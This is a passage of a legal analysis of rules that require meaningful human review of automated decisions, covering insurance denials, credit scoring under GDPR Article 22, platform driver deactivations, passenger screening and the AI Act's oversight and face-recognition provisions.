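Texas went furthest in restricting the software. Its SB 815 forbids reviewers to use an automated decision system to make an adverse determination "wholly or partly", but allows them to use one for administrative support and fraud detection. PxDx would almost certainly violate this rule. Scheduling reviews with nH Predict might count as administrative support, if UnitedHealth's account of the tool is right. It is less clear whether a doctor who reads a recommended denial, checks the file and agrees has "partly" used the software to make the determination.

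Arizona's HB 2175, in force since July 2026, requires the insurer's medical director to individually review each denial based on medical necessity and exercise "independent medical judgment". The director may not rely solely on a recommendation from any other source, whether a nurse or a program. Requiring individual review rules out batch signing almost by definition, but the word "solely" leaves room for a doctor to glance at one page of the file and then follow the recommendation. California instead requires a clinician competent in the particular issues, which is better for a patient with a rare cancer whose insurer's medical director is a paediatrician.

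Maryland's HB 820 follows California in barring software from denying, delaying or modifying care. It also requires insurers to tell the state regulator in their regular reports whether they used such a tool in adverse decisions. This could help with the problem that defeated Kisting-Leung, who could not show that PxDx had handled her claim, but the reports would not tell an individual patient much. California lets regulators inspect the tools, and Texas lets its insurance commissioner audit their use at any time. None of these provisions sets a minimum review time or requires the insurer to log which records the doctor opened, so an inspector could examine the software thoroughly and still not know whether the doctor read the file.

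These laws also leave out many patients. Federal law overrides most state regulation of Medicare Advantage plans, so SB 1120 would probably not have helped Lokken even if he had lived in California. State insurance laws generally do not apply to employers that pay their workers' medical bills themselves and hire a company like Cigna only to administer the plan. For employer plans that buy insurance, Drozd held that federal law on employee benefits does not displace section 1367.01(e), because the rule regulates insurance. In his view, Californians can no longer accept decisions by non-clinicians in exchange for a lower premium. The same reasoning should apply to SB 1120.

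### Why software may approve

The older rules apply only to refusals, so software may approve a claim in a fraction of a second. Cigna says this was the purpose of PxDx. SB 1120 is slightly ambiguous because it also says that only a clinician may make "a determination of medical necessity", which seems to include a finding that care is necessary. But the Act expressly bans only denying, delaying and modifying care, and it builds on a rule about refusals, so automatic approvals are probably still lawful.

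Requiring a doctor only for denials makes sense because a wrong denial harms the patient. When software wrongly refuses a scan, the patient may go without it or pay the bill, and most patients never appeal. A wrong approval loses the insurer some money, and the insurer can correct the program. Requiring a doctor for every approval would also delay care that nobody disputes. Approvals of useless care do raise premiums, and some unneeded treatment is harmful, but the insurer already has a strong financial reason to catch those mistakes. Florida's courts accepted a contractor's sorting of traffic images on a similar basis, because the drivers it filtered out only benefited.

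The scope of a duty that applies only to refusals depends on what counts as a refusal. One of the Cigna plaintiffs, Amanda Bredlow, had a claim denied because the procedure code was "missing or invalid". That reason is administrative, so a rule about medical necessity would not require a doctor to make the denial. An insurer could avoid some reviews by denying more claims for paperwork errors.

Partial approvals raise a similar problem. If a doctor asks for 30 days of nursing care and the insurer approves 20, California law would treat this as a modification, and the Medicare Advantage rule covers partly adverse decisions. But if software approves ten days and schedules another review for day ten, the insurer has not yet refused anything, so no doctor has to look at the case. On day ten the family has to show again that the patient needs to stay, and the law requires a clinician to review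 the case only if the insurer then proposes to stop paying.

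## Credit scores and driver deactivations under European data protection law

Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main data protection law, restricts decisions that no person makes, whereas US rules on insurance denials specify who must make the refusal. It gives people the right "not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing" if the decision has legal or similarly significant effects on them. The regulation's preamble gives as examples the automatic refusal of an online credit application and online recruitment without any human intervention.

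An organisation may still let software decide alone in three situations, with tighter limits for sensitive data such as health records:

- It needs the decision to enter into or carry out a contract with the person.
- EU or national law authorises the decision and includes suitable safeguards.
- The person has given explicit consent.

Under the exceptions in Article 22, the person can still ask for human intervention, give their own view and contest the decision. But this can all happen after the software has refused the loan, so in these cases Article 22 guarantees only review after the decision.

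Article 22 covers only decisions based "solely" on automated processing, so its application depends on human involvement. A lender whose software refuses a loan automatically needs an exception, but Article 22 may not apply at all if an employee looks at the same score and then refuses the loan. The applicant may then also lose the right to "meaningful information about the logic involved". Metikoš (2023) describes a long-running dispute over whether that right covers every automated decision or only those under Article 22, and Austria's highest administrative court has adopted the narrower view. In much of the litigation, borrowers and drivers are seeking this information to learn why a company turned them away, and they may first have to establish that no human really made the decision.

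To prevent rubber-stamping, joint guidelines from EU data protection regulators require reviewers to have the authority and competence to change the result and to consider all the relevant data. A senior manager who sees only a score and a "confirm" button fails this test, as does a trainee who reads the whole file but may not depart from the score. The test sets no minimum time per case and no minimum share of the system's proposals that reviewers must reject or change.

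### A score that is already the decision

SCHUFA, a German credit agency, calculates scores that estimate how likely consumers are to pay their debts, and supplies these scores to banks, landlords and other businesses. After SCHUFA sent a lender negative information about a woman identified in the court papers as OQ, the lender refused her a loan. When OQ asked SCHUFA for the data it held on her, it told her the score and described its methods in broad terms, but withheld the factors and their weights as trade secrets. It said that it only supplied information and that its customers made the decisions.

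The EU Court of Justice (CJEU) rejected that argument in December 2023. The reasoning in the CJEU's *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), better known as the SCHUFA judgment, follows the three conditions in Article 22:

1. The word "decision" is broad enough to include the result of calculating a credit score.
2. The calculation is profiling by software, so it is solely automated.
3. The score significantly affects the applicant if the lender "draws strongly" on it. The German court that referred the case had found that banks refused a loan in almost all cases if the score was too low.

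The CJEU also found that counting only the bank's refusal as a decision would leave a gap in protection. SCHUFA would not have to explain the score because it had not made a decision, and the bank could not explain it because banks generally do not know how SCHUFA calculates scores.

Under the SCHUFA judgment, human review can come before the refusal of a loan and still be too late. Suppose SCHUFA sends a bank a score on Monday, a loan officer reads it and refuses the loan on Wednesday, and the letter goes out on Thursday. The officer acted before execution, but if the bank practically always follows a low score, the decision that counts is Monday's score, and no person took part in it.

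The judgment does not examine what the bank's staff did with the score. The result depends on the referring court's finding about how banks behave, so other facts could lead to another result (Verfassungsblog, 2023). Imagine two banks that each refuse 97 of 100 applicants with low scores. At the first, officers see the score beside a red warning and click "refuse". At the second, officers read the payslips and existing debts before they see the score, and these applicants' files happen to look bad. Only the first bank draws strongly on the score, so a high refusal rate does not prove reliance on a score, though it is good evidence of it.

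SCHUFA could hardly have a person assess every consumer it scores, so in practice either the lender has to give the score less weight or an exception has to cover it. The CJEU confirmed that Article 22 is a prohibition, which an organisation can breach even if nobody invokes it. The obvious candidate for an exception was a German statute on scoring, but the referring court had serious doubts about it because it regulated only the use of scores, not their calculation. The CJEU left the German court to decide whether the statute qualified.

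### Who has to show that the score decided

A refused applicant does not know how SCHUFA calculated the score or how the bank used it. German courts disagreed about how much such an applicant must prove. PayTechLaw's *The Determining Role of the Schufa Score in Third-Party Decisions* describes a May 2024 ruling in which the Leipzig regional court held that an abstract risk was enough and prohibited SCHUFA from automatically calculating and forwarding the scores. Another court reasoned that in highly automated, high-volume business a negative SCHUFA result almost always leads to a refusal, except perhaps for large loans. It awarded the claimant €3,000 for several violations.

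Appeals courts were stricter. OLG Nürnberg's *Automatisiertes Scoringverfahren stellt keine automatisierte Entscheidung im Einzelfall dar* (2025) held that scoring does not count as an automated decision merely because the score might influence a decision. Three weeks later, OLG München's *Kein Unterlassungsanspruch gegen automatisiertes Scoring* (2025) refused an injunction because the claimant had not identified any decision that rested mainly on the score.

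Four people had complained that the explanations SCHUFA gave them in 2023 were inadequate, and the appeals court in Dresden had ordered SCHUFA to disclose more, including how it weighted its criteria. On 21 October 2026, Germany's Federal Court of Justice set those orders aside and sent the cases back because the Dresden court had not checked whether the scores had determined anyone's decision to enter or end a contract. According to dpa-AFX's *Auskunft über Schufa-Score* (2026), the claimants must in principle prove that they did, but need only show that SCHUFA sent a score to a company and that the company made an unfavourable decision at around the same time. The court then presumes that the score was decisive.

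*Transparenz erst, wenn es wehtut*, a commentary published on netzpolitik.org, welcomes the presumption because a rejected customer no longer needs the bank's internal memos. But it objects that people can examine the algorithm only after they have lost the loan or the flat.

Under the presumption, if a bank in Kassel refuses a loan two days after it receives a score, the court assumes that the score decided the matter, even if a loan officer signed the refusal. SCHUFA would presumably have to show that the officer had other reasons, which would be difficult because it does not know what happened inside the bank either. It might therefore need banks to record how their officers reach decisions, which would be a useful side effect.

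Reuters' *Schufa erzielt am BGH Teilerfolg über Auskunftspflicht* (2026) notes that a new German law, in force since 20 November 2026, requires SCHUFA to explain its calculations even if the consumer has suffered no disadvantage. The four cases also concern SCHUFA's older scores, which it began to replace in March 2026. Disputes about explanations may therefore become rarer in Germany. But the presumption is an interpretation of the GDPR, so it should still help someone challenge an automated refusal itself.

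Austria's highest administrative court also requires a concrete decision. In Verwaltungsgerichtshof (2026), a man wanted a credit agency to explain a score that a mail-order company had requested in April 2019. The lower court had found that a negative score could lead the company's system to refuse payment by instalments or invoice, but had not established whether the company had refused him anything. In its appeal, the agency asked whether it was enough that it might have contributed to an automated decision "somehow, somewhere, at some time", and the court said it was not. The German presumption would have helped the man only if he could have pointed to a refusal in the spring of 2019.

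Regulators have begun to apply the SCHUFA judgment directly. In September 2025 the Austrian data protection authority prohibited the credit agency KSV1870 from scoring one complainant for use in automated decisions without their consent, according to datenschutz notizen's *Automated credit scoring under scrutiny in Europe*. The agency can comply only if it knows whether a human at the company using the score actually makes the decision.

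### Advisers with the final say

Two weeks after the SCHUFA judgment, the same Austrian court applied it to a public body whose officials made the final decisions. The Austrian employment service had developed AMAS, a program that estimates a job seeker's chances of finding work. It used data including age group, sex, education, health limitations, care duties and previous career to sort people into groups with high, medium or low chances (Verwaltungsgerichtshof, 2023). According to VOL.AT's *Court Sides with AMS on Algorithm*, most support was to go to the middle group, so people in the low group could miss out on an expensive training course.

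Advisers were to discuss the result with the job seeker, record any disagreement and make the final decision. In conversation, they could also learn about things the program ignored, such as motivation, debts or housing problems. The data protection authority nevertheless banned the system in August 2020, before its planned launch in January 2021. It argued, among other things, that advisers with less time per person might routinely adopt the program's result. A lower court lifted the ban that December. It relied on the service's binding guidelines and training, and treated what advisers might do in practice as a separate question.

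The Verwaltungsgerichtshof overturned that ruling. It held that the advisers' final say did not settle the matter, because the banks in the SCHUFA case also had the final say. Guidelines and training might show that the grouping did not depend *exclusively* on the program, but the program could still be decisive. The lower court had to hear the case again because it had not established what else the advisers considered or how much weight they gave it.

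The Austrian reading takes the SCHUFA reasoning further than the CJEU needed to. In SCHUFA, one company produced the score and another used it, and neither could or would explain the refusal. The employment service did both and could have explained its own program. But the job seeker is no better off when the same body produces and uses the score, and the Austrian reading at least focuses on how much the adviser's own judgment changes the result, which is the right fact to examine. If advisers moved 30 of every 100 people to a different group, AMAS would look like advice. If they moved only one, it would look like the decision, unless the program was almost always right.

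On 1 September 2025 the lower court again ruled for the employment service. According to Eurofound's *Austrian Court (BVwG) rules Public Employment Service (AMS) Algorithm Complies with GDPR* (2025), the court found that advisers kept full authority to decide and could use additional information to override the program. This reasoning seems similar to that of 2020. The power to override is little evidence of how often advisers use it, and the court could not examine nationwide override rates because the program had never been used nationwide.

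The employment service gained little from winning. It had already deleted the data and the program in autumn 2020. Its head, Johannes Kopf, estimated that the lost work was worth about €2.5 million and said the service would not revive AMAS.

### Drivers accused of fraud

Uber told several drivers that it had deactivated their accounts for fraud. They could no longer work through the app and lost much of their income. WageIndicator's *April 2023* notes that the drivers had no personal contact with Uber, and BDK Advokati's *Uber judgment* adds that Uber called the decisions final and ruled out reactivation. The drivers argued that software had dismissed them. According to Personnel Today, Uber replied that human teams had reviewed the decisions.

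The Amsterdam Court of Appeal ruled for the drivers in April 2023, eight months before the SCHUFA judgment. It rejected Uber's reliance on a "human in the loop" and found on the facts that the reviews were only symbolic (Eurofound's *Amsterdam Court of Appeal rules Uber violated data protection rights* (2023)). The court examined whether the reviewers had contributed anything, whereas the US Tax Court accepts a supervisor's signature on a penalty without asking what the supervisor did.

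The drivers could not have proved what happened in Uber's offices, but Article 5(2) of the GDPR makes an organisation responsible for complying with the regulation's basic principles and requires it to "be able to demonstrate compliance". A company that relies on human review should therefore have to produce evidence of it. Uber's account of its teams did not persuade the court. More specific records might have, such as who reviewed each driver's case, what training they had, which trips they examined and how often they cleared a driver whom the software had flagged.

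The lack of contact with the driver also matters. Suppose the software flags a driver because two accounts have logged in from the same phone. The driver could explain that a brother, also a driver, borrowed the phone for a week when his own broke. A reviewer who sees only the logins cannot discover this, and so cannot consider all the relevant data. For fraud especially, a meaningful review probably requires asking the driver for an explanation before deactivation, or at least suspending the account only briefly while someone asks.

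The burden of proof was different in the German SCHUFA cases, where the claimants had to show a refusal before any presumption helped them. The difference is justified because Uber had made the decisions itself and held the records of any review, whereas SCHUFA had sold a score to another company.

In a related case in 2021, an Amsterdam court found that software at the ride-hailing company Ola had deducted money from drivers' pay without human involvement. Ola's deductions were the simpler case because the company had no reviewing team to defend. The drivers' lawyer, Anton Ekker, told UK Human Rights Blog (2021) that, to his knowledge, no court had previously found that workers were subject to automated decisions under Article 22. The Court of Appeal also ruled on Ola in 2023.

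The Uber drivers mainly won an explanation. The court held that Uber could not use trade secrets to withhold information relevant to explaining the decisions. Personnel Today reports that the Amsterdam District Court later ordered Uber to pay the drivers €584,000 in penalties for failing to comply, plus €4,000 for each further day. A penalty that large gives other platforms a reason to keep better records of their reviews. But the order came months after the appeal ruling, and even longer after the drivers lost their accounts.

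### The UK defines "meaningful"

The UK moved from a general ban to permission with safeguards on 5 February 2026, when four new articles, 22A to 22D, replaced Article 22. Erskine-Fox (2026) notes in *Automated decision-making in a post-DUAA world* that the new articles do not apply to earlier decisions.

UK legislation now defines a decision as solely automated if "there is no meaningful human involvement in the taking of the decision". The phrase also appears in the parallel rules for law enforcement, *Automated individual decision-making* (2018), as amended. The looser recital that LOTI pointed out cannot override this definition. The rules therefore still apply when an employee merely clicks through a list of rejections.

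The consequences of failing the test are much milder in Britain than in the EU. Suppose a British employer's software rejects 4,000 of 5,000 job applicants overnight. Under the old rules, the employer needed an exception or a human who really decided. Now it may generally let the software reject applicants without anyone looking at their applications first, provided that it informs them and lets them make representations, obtain human intervention and contest the result.

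If a recruiter scrolls through the 4,000 names and clicks "confirm", the employer may conclude that a human was involved and that it owes the applicants none of these safeguards. The automated rejection itself might have been lawful, but pretending that a person made it deprives the applicants of their chance to ask for human review afterwards. This leaves them worse off than if the employer had openly used no reviewer.

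The ICO published its interpretation as a draft, *Automated decision-making, including profiling* (2026), on 31 March and consulted on it until 29 May. Hogan Lovells (2026) expected the final version that summer.

Chambers' *What does the ICO's warning against automated decision-making mean for AI recruitment* summarises what the regulator expects of employers. A human must be able to influence the decision before it takes effect, have the authority to change the outcome, and be actively and genuinely involved. A recruiter who could block a batch of rejections but never opens it is not actively involved, so a mere power to stop decisions is not enough. Human intervention after an applicant complains does not count either, because the rejection has already taken effect.

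The draft also defines "decision" broadly. Wiggin's *Automated decision-making* reports that the ICO would include any "conclusion or outcome" of a certain kind, not just a formal ruling. The SCHUFA judgment came after Brexit and does not bind British courts, so a UK credit agency could still argue that it only prepares decisions when it produces scores. A broad definition would make that argument harder.

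Employers and other organisations do not yet apply the test consistently. The regulator's *ADM impact assessment* (May 2026) cites evidence of "inconsistent implementation of meaningful human involvement". This is unsurprising, because the old rules gave organisations a strong reason to point to a human in the process but little detail on what that person should do.

### Platform workers get a stricter rule

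The EU has adopted a stricter rule than Article 22 for people who work through apps such as Uber. The Platform Work Directive, adopted in October 2024, requires a human being to make any decision to restrict, suspend or terminate a worker's account. It omits Article 22's exceptions for contracts and consent, which a platform might try to use through its terms of service. California's health insurance law similarly requires a person to make decisions to deny coverage.

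The Directive also covers other equally detrimental decisions. These should include leaving an account open but no longer sending it work, although someone would have to notice that the software was doing so. The Directive allows more automation for less drastic decisions. *A window of opportunity at risk* summarises the scheme as requiring humans to take or review decisions with major consequences for working conditions.

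The strict rule is hard to apply well in urgent cases. If a passenger reports at two on Sunday morning that a driver seems drunk, the platform has good reason to suspend the account at once, and under the Directive a person has to make that decision. A large platform can keep someone on duty overnight, but a small one may find this expensive, and an employee who handles such reports alone at night may suspend every driver who is reported. In that situation, the best the rule can achieve is probably a quick human decision followed by a careful review the next day.

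It is also unclear how much the human reviewer must do. Uber could say its reviewing teams "took" the decisions in the Amsterdam case, just as Cigna said its medical directors made the denials they signed in batches. A court that follows the Amsterdam approach would ask whether the reviewers contributed anything of their own. National legislators could make that easier to determine by requiring companies to record the reviewer's reasons, or to contact the worker before a termination.

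Member states have so far been slow to put the Platform Work Directive into national law, which was due by 2 December 2026. In May, the German government was still drafting its bill and did not plan to extend the rules beyond platform work (DLA Piper, *Germany moves forward on transposing the Platform Work Directive (update)*, 2026). In August, Szabová's *Czech Republic progresses implementation of the Platform Work Directive* (2026) described progress across the EU as slow. The Czech Republic had published a draft law by then, but expected its key provisions to take effect on 1 January 2027, a month after the deadline.

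Much of the political argument has been about another part of the Directive, its presumption that platform workers are employees if the platform controls their work. The Directive leaves the details of this presumption to member states, and Parekh and Bell, in *EU Platform Work Directive*, treat those national choices as a main source of uncertainty for companies. *A window of opportunity at risk* criticizes the German debate for narrowing to such questions of legal classification. As a result, the rule on human decisions could enter national law in little more than the Directive's own words, with no guidance on what the human has to do.

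A directive generally binds states and does not by itself impose duties on private companies, so a driver in a country that has missed the deadline usually cannot enforce the new rule against a platform. The GDPR does apply directly. If the platform deactivates the driver's account, the driver can still rely on Article 22, subject to its exceptions and to any dispute over whether the platform's reviewers really made the decision.

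## Passenger screening and face recognition in the European Union

EU law on airline passengers requires a person to review each software match before the police can act on it. In a 2022 ruling, a court also explained what that person has to do, which the Platform Work Directive does not specify.

Under the Passenger Name Record (PNR) directive, airlines send the booking details of everyone who flies between the EU and other countries to a national office called a passenger information unit. Governments may extend the scheme to flights within the EU. The details include names, itineraries and means of payment. Before the plane arrives or leaves, screening works like this:

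1. The unit's software compares each booking with databases, such as lists of wanted people, and with criteria that the unit has set in advance. A positive result is a "hit".
2. A member of staff reviews the hit. Under *Directive (EU) 2016/681* (2016), every hit must be "individually reviewed by non-automated means" before the unit sends it to the police or another authority.
3. That authority decides what to do about the passenger. It may not take a decision that significantly affects someone only because of the automated processing.

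If no reviewer is available, the hit stays in the unit and the passenger is free to leave. The directive therefore requires a prior human decision, and that decision comes early, because the police should not receive the hit until someone has checked it.

### Five wrong hits out of six

A Belgian human rights group, the Ligue des droits humains, challenged Belgium's law on passenger data, and the country's Constitutional Court referred the case to the EU Court of Justice. The EU court's *Judgment of the Court (Grand Chamber)* (2022) cites European Commission figures for 2018 and 2019 showing that at least five out of six people identified by the screening software turned out to be false positives on individual review.

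The Court upheld the directive anyway. It noted that the software had helped find some passengers who did present a risk, and held that the system's suitability "essentially depends" on the human review working properly. The digital rights network EDRi called the outcome regrettable in *Mass surveillance of external travellers may go on, says EU’s highest court* (2022). Verfassungsblog (2023) points out that the Court never said how many false positives would be too many.

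Reviewers who reject at least five in six hits are plainly not rubber-stamping. In Aventura, by comparison, police officers rejected only about a third of the traffic images they received. But the passenger figure is based on the reviewers' own conclusions, so it does not measure how many wrong hits they let through. Suppose the software produces 600 hits, of which 500 are wrong. Because the software is so inaccurate, even a careful reviewer who catches 90% of the wrong hits and confirms all the right ones sends the police 150 names, 50 of which belong to innocent people.

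### What the reviewer has to do

After the review, the unit may pass on a hit only if something in it can support a reasonable suspicion of terrorism or serious crime. It must also hold back hits that it has reason to believe are discriminatory. The Court held that reviewers need clear, precise and objective criteria for these decisions, and that the unit needs a uniform practice so that a passenger's treatment does not depend on which reviewer handles the hit.

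A reviewer can quickly dismiss a match between a passenger and a warrant for someone with the same name but a different date of birth. It is harder to review a hit based on a screening criterion, such as buying a one-way ticket in cash on the day of travel. Confirming that the passenger did so only repeats the software's work. To add anything, the reviewer needs to know what else would make the purchase suspicious and what would explain it. The Court required the screening criteria to take account of both incriminating and exonerating circumstances, and good review criteria would presumably do the same.

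Discrimination is difficult to detect from a single file. Each flag for a ticket bought with cash may look justified, even if 80 of the 100 passengers flagged that month belong to one ethnic minority. Someone has to look at the totals, although the Court also expects the review criteria to help individual reviewers check for discrimination.

The unit must keep documentation of the whole process, including the individual review, so that others can check whether it was lawful. The ruling bars governments from keeping every passenger's data for more than six months, but the European Data Protection Board's *Statement 2/2025 on the implementation of the PNR Directive* (2025) concludes that the five-year period for logs and other documentation still applies. A supervisor's signature alone, which is enough for a US tax penalty, would not be enough here, because it does not show how the reviewer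 applied the criteria.

The police must also take the review into account and, where applicable, prefer its result to the software's. If a passenger challenges their decision, the court must be able to examine all the grounds and evidence, including the criteria and how the programs work, and so must the passenger, unless state security is at risk. Before a court challenge, the authorities may keep the criteria secret, but they must make sure the passenger can understand how the criteria and programs work. According to Verfassungsblog, this implies a duty to notify people after a confirmed match, which neither the directive nor most national laws expressly contain. Without a notice, a passenger whom officers take aside could easily think the check was random.

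It is unclear how many units work this way. In March 2025, almost three years after the ruling, the EDPB found a "substantial lack of implementation efforts" across the member states.

### Software that changes its own criteria

The directive lets units screen passengers against "pre-determined" criteria. The Court held that this word rules out self-learning systems that can change the criteria, or their weighting, without human intervention or review.

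The Court's main worry was that nobody might be able to tell why a self-learning system had produced a hit. With the cash-ticket rule, a reviewer can check whether the passenger paid in cash and whether that means anything in this case. If a model gives the passenger a score of 0.87 and no reason, the reviewer can only search the booking for something odd or trust the score. The Court thought that self-learning systems were therefore liable to make the individual review redundant. They might also deprive passengers of an effective remedy, since a passenger cannot challenge a criterion as discriminatory if nobody can identify it.

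The ruling is less clear about a model that engineers train on old bookings and then freeze. A frozen model does not change its own criteria, so in one sense they are pre-determined. But it can be just as opaque as one that keeps learning, and a reviewer would have the same trouble understanding its scores. The Court's reasoning probably excludes an opaque frozen model too, even if its wording does not quite do so. A short list of rules that software derived from past cases and a person read and approved would be easier to defend.

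### What Article 14 requires

The EU's AI Act takes a looser approach for most of the systems it classifies as high-risk, which include many used in policing, migration, employment and public benefits. The current text, on the European Commission's *Article 14* page, requires developers to design these systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, the overseers must be able to:

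- understand what the system can and cannot do, and monitor it
- stay aware of automation bias
- interpret the output correctly
- disregard, override or reverse the output
- stop the system

Under Article 14, the benefits agency in the opening example could therefore let its software suspend payments before anyone had looked at the cases, provided that staff could understand, override and stop the software. Article 22 of the GDPR might still forbid the suspension.

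The Commission had considered stronger wording. *Legal Requirements for Human Oversight Within the AI-Act-Proposal* (Griesel and Matschak, 2025) describes a 2020 Commission policy paper that listed several possible forms of oversight. In one, an output has no effect until a person has reviewed and validated it. In another, it takes effect immediately and a person can revise it later. Article 14 requires measures "commensurate with the risks, level of autonomy and context of use" but does not specify which form to use. This leaves room for Krzysztof Wojdyło's argument that irreversible actions need review beforehand.

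According to the European Commission's *Article 26* page, organisations that use these systems must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. They must also keep the automatic logs they control for at least six months. That is short compared with the five years for passenger screening, and the logs may no longer exist if someone complains a year later.

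An organisation cannot avoid these duties by adding a human reviewer, although it can sometimes do so under Article 22. The law firm Arthur Cox notes that, under the Commission's draft guidelines, human involvement does not affect whether a system is high-risk.

### Two people for each face

Article 14(5) is much stricter, but it covers only remote biometric identification. Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) reproduces the definition, which covers software that identifies people without their active involvement, typically at a distance, by comparing biometric data such as face images with a database. When a passport gate compares a traveller's face with the photograph in her own passport, the Act calls this verification instead.

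For remote identification, the user may not act on a match unless it has been "separately verified and confirmed by at least two natural persons" with the competence, training and authority for the task. For example, if a stadium uses face recognition to find banned fans, assuming data protection law allows it, stewards cannot turn a man away on the basis of a match until two people have separately confirmed that he is the man on the list.

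The Act imposes this double check indirectly. The developer must build in or specify oversight measures that ensure it, and the stadium must then follow the developer's instructions. Neither article makes an action based on an unconfirmed match void, so the man at gate 4 would need some other legal ground to seek a remedy.

The double check may not apply to the largest users of face recognition. The Act exempts police, migration, border control and asylum uses "where Union or national law considers the application of this requirement to be disproportionate". The exemption has to come from the law, so a police chief who is short of staff cannot waive the check. But a national parliament could apparently exempt its whole police force with a single provision. The Act also does not apply to systems used exclusively for national security.

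*Recital 73* of the Act relaxes the check further. The two people may work for the same organisation, and one of them may be the system's operator. The check should not cause unnecessary burden or delay, and it "could be sufficient" for the system's logs to record the two verifications automatically. A log containing two names and timestamps three seconds apart would show that two people clicked, and perhaps that the second had no time to review anything.

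### Whether the second reviewer adds anything

A second reviewer is useful only for catching mistakes that the first one misses. Suppose each reviewer wrongly confirms 10% of 1,000 false matches. With one reviewer, 100 innocent people would be stopped. With two reviewers whose mistakes are independent, both would wrongly confirm about 10 of the matches, so about 10 innocent people would be stopped.

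Now suppose that both reviewers see the software's match score, and that 100 of the 1,000 false matches have a very high score. Each reviewer trusts high scores and confirms 82% of those matches, but only 2% of the rest. Each still wrongly confirms 100 matches in total, so their individual error rates on false matches are unchanged. Assume too that they never speak to each other and that only the score links their answers.

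| | False matches | One reviewer confirms | Both confirm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Very high score | 100 | 82 | about 67 |
| Lower score | 900 | 18 | fewer than 1 |
| All | 1,000 | 100 | about 68 |

The second reviewer now saves about 32 people instead of 90. These numbers are invented, but whenever the same cue misleads both reviewers, two approvals provide much less protection than they seem to. The benefit could shrink further if the second reviewer can see that a colleague has already confirmed the match.

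Article 14(5) does not clearly prevent this. Two people who look at the same score on different screens have arguably verified the match "separately". The operator may be one of them, and has probably already seen the score. A better arrangement would hide the score and the first reviewer's answer from the second reviewer. Even then, both might see the same blurred picture of a man who resembles the suspect, so ten wrongful stops is close to the best case. It would help to give the second reviewer different evidence, such as another photograph, the suspect's height, or a prison record showing that he was in custody that day.

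### Authorisation that can come afterwards

Live face recognition compares people's faces with a watchlist as they walk past a camera. The Act generally bans the police from using it in public places, with limited exceptions (see eucrim's *Guidelines on Prohibited AI Practices*). The definition of "real-time" includes short delays, so the police cannot avoid the ban by delaying the footage by a few minutes.

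Where an exception applies, a court or an independent administrative authority must authorise each use in advance, according to the text of Article 5 reproduced by the law firm Mishcon de Reya. The police must also assess the effect on fundamental rights and register the system in an EU database. In urgent cases, they may start before registering the system, and may start without authorisation if they request it within 24 hours. If the request is refused, they must stop at once and delete the data and results.

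Suppose a child is abducted near a station in Antwerp on a Saturday evening, and the police switch on live face recognition to find a known suspect. The software matches a man on the platform, and officers hold him for two hours. On Sunday a judge decides that the case did not justify using the cameras, and the police delete everything. Deletion does not undo the detention, and if he was the wrong man, it may also remove evidence he needs for a complaint.

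In this example the officers made a decision before the stop, although no judge had. They had to, because Article 5 also forbids them to take a decision with an adverse legal effect based solely on a match. Their decision would have mattered just as much if the judge had approved the cameras on Saturday afternoon, because a judge authorises a use of the system, with its place, period and targets, and cannot know whom the software will pick out. This is a narrow standing authorisation, so someone else must make the prior human decision about the man on the platform.

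The rule for searching recorded footage is looser. When the police look for a particular suspect or convicted person, Article 26 lets them request authorisation "ex ante, or without undue delay and no later than 48 hours". It does not require urgency, so a police force could routinely search first and request authorisation afterwards. It also exempts the initial identification of a potential suspect based on objective facts directly linked to the offence. A detective who searches a database using a shop camera's picture of a robber would probably need no authorisation. As with live cameras, the police may not take a decision with an adverse legal effect based solely on the output, and they must document each use in the police file.

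The Court of Justice set a stricter rule for old passenger data. If the police want records after a flight, a court or independent authority must normally review the request first. The police may act before the review only in cases of "duly justified urgency", and the review must then follow within a short time. The EDPB adds that the reviewer must belong to a different body from the one running the investigation. The Court's rule is better on when the police may act first, but the AI Act's fixed time limits are easier to enforce because anyone can compare two timestamps. Since approvals at the IRS were backdated, it would be sensible to have software record both timestamps.

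### Dates and missing guidance

Much of this is not yet in force. National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) reports that an amendment to the AI Act, known as the Digital Omnibus, took effect on 27 July 2026. According to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, the rules for stand-alone high-risk systems, including those for biometrics and migration, now apply from 2 December 2027 instead of 2 August 2026. The rules for high-risk AI in regulated products apply from 2 August 2028.

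Systems already in use have longer to comply. Eduverse's *Entry into force, application dates and transitional provisions* reproduces the amended text, which covers most older systems only if their design changes significantly. Older systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even if their design does not change. AI components of certain large EU databases, such as those for visas and border crossings, must comply by 31 December 2030.

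The restrictions on live face recognition have applied since 2 February 2025. A police force that starts using it today therefore needs authorisation, subject to the urgency exception, but Article 14(5) does not yet require two people to confirm a match. If the force keeps the same system without major changes, that requirement may not apply to it until August 2030.

There has been little official guidance on Article 14. The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) cover only which systems are high-risk, and say that separate guidelines will cover the requirements. McClune (November 2026) was still complaining in *AI's human in the loop means you* that nobody says exactly how to provide the oversight or who the human should be. A police force that orders a face recognition system now has to work out for itself whether the second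 reviewer may see the score.

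## New state laws and drafts in California, Colorado and Illinois

In 2026 California and Colorado each passed a law on software that helps make decisions about individuals, and neither law plainly requires a person to make the decision. California's SB 947 requires a human to corroborate certain decisions to discipline or dismiss an employee. Colorado's SB 26-189 lets people ask for a human review after a refusal. Some proposals have stricter wording. A citizens' initiative in Colorado would require two people to verify an automated alert before anyone acts on it, and an Illinois bill would require "continuous" human review.

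### Corroborating a dismissal in California

Governor Gavin Newsom signed SB 947 on 30 September 2026, and it applies from 1 July 2027. The final text, which GovBuddy's *SB 947* (2026) reproduces, covers software that issues a simplified output such as a score or a recommendation. An employer's duties depend on how far it relies on that output.

- An employer may not rely solely on the software to discipline or dismiss someone.
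- If it "primarily relies" on the output, it must direct a human to corroborate the decision, and it owes the employee a written notice.
- If it relies on the output less than that, it has neither duty.

SB 947 does not define "primarily". Suppose a warehouse supervisor dismisses a packer after reading a low productivity score and two complaints from colleagues. The employer can say that the complaints mattered more, and that would be hard for anyone else to check.

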